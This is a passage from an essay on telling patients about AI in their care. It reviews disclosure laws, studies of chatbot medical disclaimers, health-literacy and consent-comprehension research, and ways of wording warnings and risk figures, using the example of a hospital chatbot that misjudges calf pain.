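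Hatherley argues against the materiality argument, which holds that doctors should disclose their use of AI because many patients would change their decisions if they knew. He argues that patients' reactions do not determine what a doctor ought to tell them. In a homophobic society, many patients might change their decisions on learning that their doctor was gay, but the doctor would still have no duty to tell them. Doctors also draw on half-remembered lectures and their last 30 patients without telling patients so. And because people often reject algorithms that perform better than humans, Hatherley doubts that a reasonable patient would be put off by the use of AI.

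Hatherley also says there is no evidence that people's aversion to algorithms extends to the doctors who use them. The 60% who told pollsters they would be uncomfortable are some evidence that it does, though they were stating an attitude, not turning down a treatment. Whether it is reasonable to avoid the AI also depends on the patient. If a system performs better on average but worse for people like her, she has good reason to want a second opinion.

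Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm defend a right to refuse diagnosis by AI because patients may act on rational concerns about how the technology will change society. Patients can use that right only if they know AI is involved. Hatherley considers the right far too broad, because patients could refuse almost any modern way of organising medicine on the same grounds, and a hospital whose X-ray machines contain machine learning would need a second set for patients who refuse AI.

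Another argument for disclosure rests on autonomy. IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked treatments by how far they were likely to extend life, which may not suit a patient who cares more about its quality. Hatherley replies that textbooks contain similar value judgements, that the clinician can still discuss the options, and that merely hearing "the AI said so" would not help the patient. The last point is right, but it only counts against telling patients that software was involved and nothing more. A cancer patient would gain a good deal from learning that the software ranked her options by survival alone.

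Patients disagree about whether they should be told that AI was used in their care. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one man compared his doctor to a plumber, whose tools he would never ask about. Another wanted to be told, so that he would know the doctor's opinion had been influenced. Physicians in the focus groups of *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* worried about overwhelming patients, while patient advocates and ethicists mostly favoured notification. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* argues that AI tools differ from other tools because they tend to prompt an action instead of supplying information, clinicians have seldom asked for them, and proof that they help is inconsistent. It also argues that what patients say they want should outweigh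 hypothetical harms from telling them.

Hatherley's most serious worry is that hospitals and developers will use disclosure to avoid blame, reasoning that a patient who was told has accepted the consequences. In an editorial described by the Greenwall Foundation, Kayte Spector-Bagdady and Alex John London similarly argue that consent cannot replace proper standards of safety and fairness. If the hospital can program its chatbot to send every question about calves to the ward, it should do that before it prints a warning. Some errors will remain, and those are the ones worth telling patients about. The comparison with a doctor's private tools also fails when the patient uses the tool, as with the chatbot.

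### What disclosure laws require at the end of 2026

The legal scholar Sara Gerke explains in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that ordinary informed consent law in the United States does not necessarily require doctors to disclose their use of AI in most cases. Exceptions include cases where a patient asks directly or the AI's role is material to a decision about surgery. State legislators have added specific duties, and the table gives these laws as enacted.

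| Rule | Applies from | Who must tell whom | What they must say |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | August 2026 | Providers of chatbots and similar systems, to users | That they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | December 2027 for most high-risk systems | Providers, to organisations that use the system | Its accuracy, its limitations and the known circumstances that affect them |
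| Italy, Law 132/2025 | October 2025 | Health services, to patients | That they use AI in the patient's care |
| California, AB 3030 | January 2025 | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices, to patients | That generative AI produced a message about the patient's health, and how to reach a person |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots, to users | That the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person could be misled, and that such chatbots may not suit some minors |
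| Texas, SB 1188 | September 2025 | Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, to patients | That they use it |
| Texas, HB 149 | January 2026 | Health care providers, to patients | That an AI system is involved in their service or treatment |

Nearly all of these are duties to say that AI is used. The European Commission's *Article 50*, which gives the official text as amended in July 2026, requires the company to tell users clearly, no later than the first interaction, that they are interacting with an AI. A line such as "You are chatting with an AI" would do. The company may leave it out if this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says companies should read that exception narrowly, and gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. It also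 predicts that the information will help people to "calibrate their trust", a prediction researchers have tested.

The European Commission approved the content of its detailed guidelines on 20 July, two weeks before the duty began, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). It put off formal adoption until every translation was ready. The guidelines apply only once adopted, but the duty's start did not depend on their adoption.

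By contrast, the European Commission's *Article 13*, from the same Act, requires the provider of a high-risk system to state in its instructions the accuracy users can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. This duty to disclose how a system fails covers findings like the one about calf pain. But the instructions go to the hospital, and Article 13 does not require the hospital to pass them on to patients. EU legislators have also delayed the duty. According to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin to Me*, they moved most of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as surgical robots, to August 2028.

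It is uncertain whether the hip chatbot would count as high-risk. The Act's list includes systems that triage emergency patients. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* notes that one module with a listed use makes the whole system high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines. A chatbot that mostly explains exercises could therefore be high-risk because one part of it decides who needs urgent care. The hospital could argue that patients recovering at home are not emergency patients, but patients with clots are emergency patients.

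California's AB 3030 comes closest to giving patients something they can use. In an online chat, the notice must stay on the screen throughout and include instructions for contacting a person. A hip patient with a sore calf would have the ward's contact details in front of him, but the notice wouldn't tell him that his symptom was a reason to use them. The law exempts messages that a licensed human provider has read and reviewed. Legislators seem to have assumed that the reviewer will catch the errors, but tired reviewers may miss them.

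The companion chatbot law, SB 243, covers systems that people talk to for company. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Operators must also publish how they respond to users who mention suicide. The warning that these chatbots may be unsuitable for some minors does concern a limitation, but parents who read it don't learn which minors or why.

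In Texas, a doctor who uses AI to help with a diagnosis must tell the patient. SB 1188 also requires the doctor to review AI-created records, and that review may protect the patient more than the disclosure does. Neither SB 1188 nor the state's other AI disclosure law requires the doctor to mention a known weakness. A dermatologist whose software performs poorly on dark skin could meet both laws' disclosure requirements by telling a Black patient only that the clinic uses AI.

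### What developers and chatbots disclose in practice

Developers who describe failures mostly write for other developers. A model card is a short document published alongside an AI model, with sections on its training, uses and limitations. Hatherley recommends using these cards to inform clinicians, but patients are unlikely to read them. When Weixin Liang and colleagues examined about 32,000 cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2024, they found that the limitations section was among those developers most often left empty.

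Users are more likely to see a warning in the answer itself. Sharma and colleagues found that the share of answers to medical questions with a disclaimer had fallen below 1% by 2025. They also gave models 1,500 medical images and report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but their own results do not support the second figure. Two of the four models from 2025 gave no disclaimers, and a third gave them only for skin images, and for just 3.1% of those. The fourth, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, included one for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. The average across the four models is about 10%, or half the 2023 rate, so the 1.05% may have a misplaced decimal point.

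Models that read the images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). Newer models tend to be more accurate, so the passage of time may explain both the higher accuracy and the fewer disclaimers. O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors* quotes the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, who suggests that companies drop disclaimers to win trust and increase use. That is plausible, but Sharma and colleagues could not see the companies' design decisions and did not establish a cause.

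Newer evidence makes the decline in disclaimers look less uniform. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models on mental health cases and collected 35,055 answers. Of these, 11% included a disclaimer that the model was an AI, not a doctor or not qualified. Twenty-one models included one in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%, and there was no clear trend from older to newer models. Only 12% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to people describing their own condition included one, which casts some doubt on the 80.7% that Sharma and colleagues reported for that model on mental health. The two teams asked different questions and detected disclaimers differently, so the rate in any one year means little by itself.

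Advice to see a professional has remained much more common. Flathers and colleagues found it in 85% of answers overall and in 95% of those to patients and caregivers. Their automated judge overcounted somewhat, finding such advice in 85% of a sample where human coders found it in 74%. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) found it in 97% of 908 answers that four models gave to real patients' questions in July 2025.

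Studies that count such advice as a disclaimer therefore produce high figures. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted it in *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, which tested ten chatbots on questions about back pain. Disclaimers appeared in 82.8% of answers to written questions, where 88.4% of the recommendations were accurate, but in only 28% of answers about scans, which the chatbots read badly. The scans came from just five cases, chosen to be difficult. If the pattern holds more widely, chatbots warn users least often when their answers are most likely to be wrong.

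A referral gives people something to do, which most disclaimers don't, but it doesn't show them where the system is weak, and nearly everyone gets one. Reis found that the models varied the referral sensibly. They more often advised seeking help immediately when doctors would consider the question urgent, and more often advised simply making an appointment when it was less urgent. But this does little to protect the hip patient with a clot. If the chatbot mistakes his clot for a strained muscle, it will probably underestimate the urgency too and only advise him to make an appointment. The hospital has counted the errors, so it can warn him about calf pain before he asks.

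## Finding out how much people understand

Printing a warning about calf pain does not ensure that a hospital's hip patients will understand it. The hospital can look up the results of health literacy tests, which try to measure how well adults cope with health information in general. It can also show the warning to some patients and find out how they interpret it. Medical researchers have done a great deal of this work, and AI researchers have done much less.

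### Measuring health literacy

The Rapid Estimate of Adult Literacy in Medicine (REALM), an early test from 1991, asks patients to read 66 medical words aloud. The words get steadily harder, and patients score a point for each one they pronounce correctly. A score of 44 or less counts as low, according to *Low health literacy predicts decline in physical function among older adults*. *Chinese health literacy scale for tuberculosis patients* objects that testing word recognition doesn't measure understanding. Someone may pronounce "jaundice" perfectly without knowing what it is.

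In other tests, patients complete tasks. The Test of Functional Health Literacy in Adults, which is based on prescription labels and appointment slips, includes 17 questions that involve numbers. Patients also read passages with every fifth to seventh word missing and choose each missing word from four options. The Newest Vital Sign is much shorter. An interviewer gives the patient the nutrition label from a tub of ice cream and asks six questions about it. Four or more correct answers count as adequate literacy.

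These tasks are closer to what patients do, but the examiner supplies the document and asks the question. At home, a patient has to realise there is a question, find an answer, and judge whether to believe it. *The Impact of Social Determinants of Health on Australian Women's Capacity* notes that the tests do not measure whether people can find or appraise information.

Questionnaires cover more of these skills by asking people how hard they find them. In the version that most European surveys now use, people rate 12 tasks from "very easy" to "very difficult", and their score is the percentage they call easy. But people can only report difficulties they have noticed. *Health literacy and its correlates among adults surveyed in Kuwait* reports that 93% of 1,846 adults rated understanding medication instructions as easy or very easy. A person who misreads a label without realising it would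 give the same answer. Someone who knows a lot about medicine may rate comparing treatments as difficult because they recognise how hard it is.

### How common low health literacy is

In 2003, the US government tested adults across the country on a set of tasks and sorted them into four levels of health literacy. *The Health Literacy of America's Adults* (Kutner, Greenberg and colleagues, 2006) reports that 53% were at the Intermediate level. The National Academies report that 12% were at the top level, Proficient, which leaves about 35% at Basic or Below Basic. Even at the Intermediate level, only two-thirds could work out from a label when to take a medicine.

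*Evaluating the Readability, Accessibility, and Quality of Online Health Information* states that nearly 88% of US adults have inadequate health literacy. That number seems to count everyone who scored below Proficient, including the 53% whom the government rated Intermediate. The same article cites a 2023 assessment of general literacy in which 28% of US adults could understand simple sentences at most, up from 19% in 2017. The 28% figure may be more useful to somebody writing a one-line notice.

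Newer American studies of health literacy are smaller. *Sociodemographic disparities in health literacy among American adults* reports that more than 60% of the 2,829 people who took the Newest Vital Sign test online in 2022 did not have adequate health literacy. HealthDay's *Limited health literacy common in middle aged primary care patients* (2026) reports much lower rates of limited health literacy among 942 patients in Chicago, with 13.2% scoring low and 19.3% marginal.

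*Executive Summary of the International Report on the Methodology, Results, and Recommendations* (Pelikan, Straßmayr and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey of 42,445 adults in 17 countries in Europe between 2019 and 2021. The hardest of the 12 tasks was judging the advantages and disadvantages of different treatments, which patients need to do in shared decision making. On average 42% found it difficult, and in one country 71% did. Only 8% found it difficult to act on advice from a doctor or pharmacist. The share with "limited" health literacy ranged from 25% to 72% across countries, according to *Improving health literacy using the power of digital communications*. Some of that spread probably comes from differences in survey method, since interviewers in Russia got answers from 94% of the people they approached and the French web survey got answers from 4%.

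The figure from the latest large survey is even higher. Jordan and Löbl (2026), in *Generic health literacy of adults in Germany*, asked 26,817 adults the same 12 questions in 2024 and classed about 81% as having lower health literacy. Researchers were due to finish collecting data for the next international survey in June 2026, according to *About the OHL Project*, a page from M-POHL, the network that runs the survey.

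The measured rate of limited health literacy depends heavily on where researchers draw the line, so the German result does not show that four in five Germans cannot follow a medicine label. The Kuwaiti survey used a 16-task version in which people had to call at least 13 tasks easy to count as "sufficient", so a person who admitted to difficulty with four tasks had limited health literacy. The rates of 13%, 60% and 81% come from different instruments with different thresholds and cannot be used to rank Chicago against Germany. By any of these measures, though, a hospital that writes only for confident readers will confuse at least a substantial minority of its patients.

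### What patients understand of consent

A population survey cannot show whether a particular patient understood a particular form. For that, researchers question people who have consented to something.

Falagas, Korbila and colleagues (2009), in *Informed consent: how much and what do patients understand?*, reviewed 23 studies of consent to surgery and 30 of consent to research. Patients' overall understanding was adequate in 6 of the 21 surgical studies that measured it (29%), and their understanding of the risks was adequate in 5 of 14 (36%). Understanding was somewhat better in the studies of consent to research. Participants adequately understood the aim of the research in 54% of the studies that measured this, randomisation in 50%, and their right to withdraw in 44%.

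Those percentages are shares of studies, not of patients. Two later reviews, discussed below, cite them as if about half of all patients had understood. A study in which 65% of patients understood the risks might count as showing adequate or inadequate understanding, depending on the standard applied, so readers cannot tell from the review how many patients did not understand.

*The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) included only studies of clinical trials that had tested knowledge with a published questionnaire, and excluded any that only asked patients whether they felt informed. Of 4,263 articles, 14 qualified. The right to withdraw was among the best understood elements, with 63% to 100% of participants answering correctly. For randomisation, which means that chance decides who gets which treatment, the range was 10% to 96%.

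The same people could understand one element well and another badly. Of 50 American cancer patients in one of the 14 studies, 90% knew they could leave the trial, but only 20% understood that the benefit was uncertain and that taking part carried extra risk. In a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, 85% of urban participants and 21% of rural ones understood that taking part was voluntary. In several of Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's studies, a majority understood randomisation, placebos and risks, so their conclusion that only a small minority did is too sweeping.

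Some patients may have understood the information when they consented and later forgotten it. Researchers gave one of the questionnaires up to five years after consent. But in an Italian study, people with multiple sclerosis could look up the answers in the form, and the share who answered correctly about risk still ranged from 7% to 100%.

Patients also overestimated how much they understood. In a study of 105 people in arthritis trials in Argentina, 83.5% remembered reading the whole form and 51.4% rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% showed a high level of knowledge when tested. If a hospital asks patients whether they understood, many who did not will therefore say yes.

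Two larger reviews pooled results to estimate how many participants understand each element. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, combined 103 studies. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials*, updated that work with 117 studies and 22,118 participants. The two reviews' results differ widely on some elements. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest results that Wu and colleagues found when analysing the least developed, developing and developed countries separately.

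| Element | Nguyen and colleagues | Wu and colleagues, all studies | Wu and colleagues, by country group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 66.2% | 97.5% | 50.7% to 88.8% |
| Taking part is voluntary | 74.7% | 67.3% | 71.0% to 79.8% |
| Randomisation | 52.1% | 39.4% | 51.9% to 65.7% |
| Placebo | 53.3% | 4.8% | 24.9% to 64.0% |

In every row, the newer review's overall figure lies outside the range of its own country groups. An ordinary weighted average of the groups would fall within that range, so the overall and group figures probably come from different calculations. One common method weights each study by *n*/(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *n* is the number of participants and *p* is the proportion who understood. A study in which 1% understood then counts about 25 times as much as an equally large one in which half did, so a few extreme studies can pull the overall figure towards 0% or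 100%. Whether or not this happened, the 4.8% for placebo is doubtful. Nguyen and colleagues used a method that allows for differences between studies, and their estimate of roughly half is more believable.

The elements that people understand best are mostly ones they know from everyday life, such as joining something and being able to leave it. Randomisation is harder to understand because patients expect a doctor to choose the treatment that suits them, but in a randomised trial a computer picks it by chance.

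### What a readability formula counts

Testing patients takes time, while a word processor can score a consent form in a second. The most widely used formula, Flesch Reading Ease, needs only two averages:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A text that scores above 60 out of 100 should be easy for most people. Other formulas convert similar counts into years of schooling. One of them, SMOG (Simple Measure of Gobbledygook), counts words of three or more syllables in sentences from the beginning, middle and end of the text.

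*Readability of Informed Consent Forms for Medical and Surgical Clinical Procedures* (García-Álvarez and García-Sánchez, 2025) reviewed 26 studies that had scored 13,940 forms in six languages. It reports poor readability for 76.3%, but describes that figure once as a share of forms and once as a share of studies. Scores also depended on the formula used. Many Turkish forms scored as difficult on formulas designed for English, but the same forms mostly scored as normal on formulas designed for Turkish.

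Long sentences and long words slow readers down, so a bad readability score is a reason to rewrite a form, but a good score is much weaker evidence that people will understand it. The prescription instruction "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily" has seven words and nine syllables, which gives it a Flesch score of about 91, or very easy. It would get the same score with its words in reverse order. ChatGPT's notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important information", scores about 10, or very difficult, largely because "ChatGPT" and "information" have four syllables each, although hardly anyone who uses ChatGPT will struggle to read its name. Flesch's formula was meant for longer passages.

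Readability formulas also do not account for type size, layout, or what readers already know, and they cannot show whether anyone reads the form. *The Definition of Placebo in the Informed Consent Forms of Clinical Trials* cites a large trial in which a more readable form did not improve comprehension, and suggests this may be because up to 69% of participants sign without reading.

### Stating an instruction and carrying it out

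The instruction about two tablets comes from an experiment that Terry Davis, Michael Wolf and colleagues published in 2006. *Patients Commonly Misunderstand Medication Instructions* (Lin, 2007) describes the procedure. In July 2003 and July 2004, the team recruited 395 English-speaking patients from the waiting rooms of three clinics in poor communities. Interviewers showed each patient five labelled pill bottles and asked how they would take each medicine. Three physicians who knew nothing about the patients marked the answers, and accepted only those that gave the correct dose, timing and duration.

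Patients gave 1,975 answers about drug labels, and 374 (19%) were wrong. According to MDedge's *Literacy Affects Drug Label Reading*, 47% of patients misunderstood at least one label. Among patients who scored at or below a sixth-grade reading level on the REALM, 63% did. Some thought a teaspoon of a child's antibiotic meant a tablespoon. But 91% of patients understood "Take one tablet by mouth once each day".

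*Safer dispensing labels for prescription medicines* (La Caze, 2018) reports a study in which researchers asked patients to state the instruction on a cough medicine labelled "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily" and to count out the tablets they would take in a day, which should have been four. Of patients with adequate literacy, 89.4% stated the instruction correctly and 80.2% counted out the correct number. Of those with low literacy, 70.7% stated it correctly but only 34.7% counted out four tablets.

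Lin writes that only patients who had stated the instruction correctly went on to count, which leaves it unclear whether the 34.7% refers to those patients or to everyone with low literacy. Of the 75 patients with low literacy, 53 (70.7%) stated the instruction correctly. The 34.7% more likely refers to all 75, because 26 out of 75 is 34.7% and no whole number out of 53 gives that percentage. So at most 26 of the 53 patients who could state the instruction could carry it out. Among patients with adequate literacy, about one in ten of those who could state the instruction failed to carry it out.

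Wolf explains in Northwestern University's *Study Finds Many Patients Don’t Understand Their Prescription Medicine Labels* (2006) that the most common wrong answer was two tablets a day. He blames the wording, since these patients could add two and two. The label, "two tablets twice daily," leaves the reader to work out that the two numbers have to be combined. MDedge adds that poor numeracy may have played a part. On either explanation, a patient can read and repeat the instruction without understanding how many tablets to take each day. Wolf concluded that having patients repeat their instructions may not be enough to prevent mistakes.

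REALM scores predicted fairly well who counted correctly, even though the test only measures pronunciation. The share who counted correctly fell from 80% of patients with adequate literacy to 63% with marginal literacy and 35% with low literacy. But a clinic that used the test to decide who needed extra help would have missed the fifth of patients with adequate literacy who counted incorrectly.

More specific wording seemed to help. In the low-literacy group, 41.3% misunderstood "take one teaspoonful by mouth three times a day", but only 17.3% misunderstood a label that said to take one tablet in the morning and one at 5 pm. One medicine was a liquid and the other a tablet, so this isn't a clean comparison, though researchers later rewrote labels along these lines. Davis and colleagues also did not observe patients at home. Most of the patients had probably not been prescribed the medicines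 they handled, and a person with a real cough might take more or less care.

### What AI users understand

Researchers measure AI literacy much as they measure health literacy, with self-rating questionnaires and with tests that have right and wrong answers. The self-ratings have the weakness already seen in Argentina. A knowledge test can show that someone knows an LLM predicts likely words, but that person may still believe a court case the chatbot made up. As with REALM, the score could predict how well people judge a chatbot's answers without measuring that skill.

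In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested that judgement. They recruited 301 American adults online and showed each one 40 questions with an LLM's answers and, usually, explanations. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some groups saw multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and world history, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o.

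The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which users do not normally see and which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers. They compared both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely estimates match the actual success rate. When it is good, answers rated 80% likely to be correct are correct about 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well estimates separate correct answers from wrong ones. If a chatbot is right three times in four and a user rates every answer 75% likely to be correct, her calibration is perfect, but she cannot use her ratings to identify the quarter of the answers that are wrong.

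Participants did poorly on both. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, their estimates differed from the actual success rate by an average of about 29 percentage points, mostly because they were too high. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better. For discrimination, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect judgement. Participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78.

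The overestimation should be discounted somewhat. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately picked questions that covered the whole range of the models' confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% of them right and PaLM 2 only 50%. Participants who expected a chatbot to perform about as well as usual would have overestimated it here even if their general opinion of it was accurate. Their difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones is harder to attribute to the choice of questions, because it does not depend on their overall opinion of the chatbot.

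This distinction shows how little a general warning can convey. A user who takes the warning seriously may lower all her estimates, which may improve her calibration but not her discrimination.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording of the answers. Some began with "I am not sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and participants adjusted their estimates to match. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones. Yet they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with a long explanation (0.54) than with a single sentence giving the answer and how sure the model was (0.57).

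People evidently understand "I am not sure", so a chatbot could help them by saying it at the right moments. In the experiment, each question appeared about equally often with each wording, regardless of the model's confidence, although the announcement from UC Irvine (2025), the researchers' university, describes the wording as linked to that confidence. The researchers matched the two afterwards by keeping only the ratings from cases where the wording happened to fit, such as "I am not sure" on an answer in which the model had little confidence. Both calibration and discrimination improved in this subset. This is good evidence that matched wording would help, but nobody in the study used a chatbot that matched its wording to its confidence.

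Participants also gave their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions, and in the matched cases their better judgement did not make these answers more accurate. They agreed with the LLM 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the LLM had been right on 39% of those questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but knew too little to correct it. A hip patient who is told that the chatbot is unsure about his calf is better off than they were, provided he also has the ward's telephone number and can ask there.

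The three models are now old, but the main limit on this approach remains with newer ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports discrimination scores of 0.70 to 0.85 for how well models' confidence separates their correct answers from their wrong ones on realistic factual questions. In its example, a model that cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also have to withhold more than half of its correct ones. Wording that faithfully reflects this confidence will sometimes express confidence in a mistake and often cast doubt on correct answers.

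There is much less evidence about whether people understand AI notices. In their survey, Google and the Ad Council Research Institute asked people which phrases they found helpful, not what they thought the phrases meant. A user who reads "Check important information" has to decide whether a question about ibuprofen counts as important, and what checking involves. If he types "Are you sure?" and the chatbot says yes, he may think he has done what the notice asked. He could make this mistake and still be able to repeat the notice word for word, as 53 of Davis's patients could repeat their label.

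The hospital could use Davis's method at very little cost. It could show 20 hip patients the warning that the chatbot is unreliable about calf pain and ask them what it means. Then it could ask what they would do if the back of their lower leg had been sore and swollen since the night before, and the chatbot told them to rest it and see how it felt on Monday. The warning has worked for the patients who say they would ring the ward, even if they never use the word "calf".

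## Writing the information and checking that it was understood

If too few of the 20 patients say they would ring the ward, the hospital has to change something. It can reword the warning, add numbers, or have somebody talk patients through it. Medical researchers have tried all three, mostly with medicine labels and consent forms.

### Explicit instructions

Davis and colleagues had found that many patients could repeat "two tablets twice daily" but could not count out the tablets. In 2009 they published a test of other ways to write a dose. They interviewed 359 adults waiting for appointments at clinics in Shreveport, Chicago and New York. Each person looked at ten pill bottles, one at a time, and explained how they would take the medicine. A blinded panel marked the answers. On the REALM word list, 195 people had adequate literacy, 109 marginal and 55 low (Maghroudi, van Hooijdonk and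 colleagues, 2021, *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions*). The table shows how many in each group understood two labels for the same dose.

| Label | Adequate literacy | Marginal literacy | Low literacy | Gap between adequate and low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily" | 71% | 57% | 33% | 38 points |
| "Take 2 pills in the morning and 2 pills in the evening" | 92% | 88% | 76% | 16 points |

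*Health Literacy and Prescribing*, an article for family doctors, gives 37% instead of 33% for the low-literacy group. A figure of 37% is impossible with 55 people, because 20 would be 36% and 21 would be 38%.

The new wording helped every group, and the low-literacy group most. About 42 of its 55 members understood the new label, compared with 18 for the old one. Errors fell, but the relative gap between people with low and adequate literacy widened. The low-literacy group was 2.3 times as likely to misunderstand the old label (67% against 29%) and three times as likely to misunderstand the new one (24% against 8%).

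Across all ten labels, patients were most often correct when the instructions named parts of the day such as "morning" (89%), followed by clock times (77%), "twice daily" (61%) and intervals such as "every 12 hours" (53%), which require some arithmetic. Maghroudi and colleagues describe an older study in which only 22% of 37 elderly patients said that "one tablet every 6 hours" meant four a day, though three could be a sensible answer for someone who sleeps through the night.

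Besides naming the times of day, the better label in the table uses "2" for "two" and "pills" for "tablets", and leaves out "by mouth", so the study doesn't show how much each change contributed. A patient could also give a good answer to the new label just by reading it aloud. A randomised experiment with 202 adults who spoke little English used a harder test, putting a day's medicine into a dosing tray. Those whose labels had explicit times, numerals and simple words, in their own language, did better than those with standard labels. This suggests that such labels help people carry out the instruction as well as state it, though the translation must have helped too.

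Warning stickers on medicines are more like AI notices than dosing instructions are. Maghroudi and colleagues report that 84% of 251 patients understood "Take with food", but only 7.6% understood a sticker about taking the medicine an hour apart from dairy products, antacids and iron preparations. They recommend one action per line, everyday words and numerals. Short wording can still be misunderstood. In a Dutch survey, mostly of first-generation immigrants, fewer than 8% chose the right meaning for "Avoid sunlight exposure". "AI can make mistakes" is also short, and it includes no action for the user to take.

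### How much to say

A longer text can also be clearer than a short one. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 334 US adults one of three consent forms for the same stroke-prevention trial. The longest was a 21-page form that a drug company had used in a real trial. The researchers made a 14-page version by cutting repetition, simplifying the language, and adding risk tables and timelines of clinic visits. They based a three-page version on a template from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Participants then answered 14 questions without access to the form.

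Readers of the 14-page form answered 79.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 65.7% for the original and 69.3% for the three-page version. Estimated reading time was 31 minutes for the original, about 17 for the 14-page form and 6 for the three-page one. Cutting the form nearly in half therefore saved time and improved understanding. Cutting it by four-fifths saved more time, but understanding was not statistically better than with the original. A readability formula would have been misleading, because the three-page form scored as slightly easier than the 14-page one.

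The largest differences were about risk. Only 31.1% of people who read the original could identify the drug's most common risk, compared with 68.2% of those who read the 14-page form. Yet 93% of those who read the original felt well informed.

Emanuel and colleagues report that the 14-page form did not improve understanding among less educated participants, although it did them no harm. But only 80 people with no education beyond high school read either of the two longer forms, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The participants were also healthy volunteers who knew a test was coming, and a timer on each page encouraged them to read it. Patients who are signing a form in a hurry may take in less.

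### Numbers people can use

A drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100 cuts the relative risk by half but the absolute risk by only one percentage point. A doctor can also give the "number needed to treat", the number of people who have to take the drug for one of them to avoid a heart attack, which here is 100. Zipkin, Umscheid and Keating (2014) reviewed experiments with such formats and found that absolute risks and visual aids could improve patients' understanding, while numbers needed to treat could make it worse. The evidence was inconclusive on whether "1 in 5" works better than "20%", and most of the studies were small and hard to compare.

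Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, points out that two publications from that year disagreed about counts (natural frequencies). A Cochrane review concluded that people understood them better than probabilities, but a publication in *Annals of Internal Medicine* concluded that they were not the best format for presenting the benefits and harms of treatment.

The term "natural frequencies" causes some of the trouble. "1 in 5" is a simple frequency. Natural frequencies, in the strict sense, start from a whole group of people and count how many fall into each combination of categories, such as having a disease and testing positive. They are most useful when someone has to work backwards from a result, as a patient does when a chatbot has just advised him to wait.

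The hospital's chatbot wrongly advised waiting in 20 of 500 urgent cases, or 4%. Suppose those 500 were among 10,000 questions altogether, and the chatbot also advised waiting in 9,000 of the 9,500 cases that were not urgent. It then advised waiting 9,020 times and was wrong 20 times, or about 2 in 1,000. That sounds very safe. But suppose 90 of the questions were about calf pain or swelling, and 40 of these were urgent. The chatbot advised waiting in 14 of the 40 urgent cases, and say in 42 of the other 50:

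share of "wait" answers that were wrong = 14 ÷ (14 + 42) = 1 in 4

All three figures describe the same chatbot. The 4% figure is useful to a manager who wants to know how many urgent cases the chatbot misses. A patient with a sore calf who has just read "wait" needs the 1 in 4 figure, because either of the others would falsely reassure him. The hospital has to decide which group of people the number should describe before it chooses between percentages and counts.

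The Making Numbers Meaningful project, which reviews this field, also separates the tasks a reader may have to do. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues) covers tasks where people look for a single probability, such as the 1 in 4. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) covers comparisons. A patient choosing between the chatbot and the ward's telephone line has to compare, so he would also need the error rate of the nurses who answer the phone.

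#### Drug facts boxes

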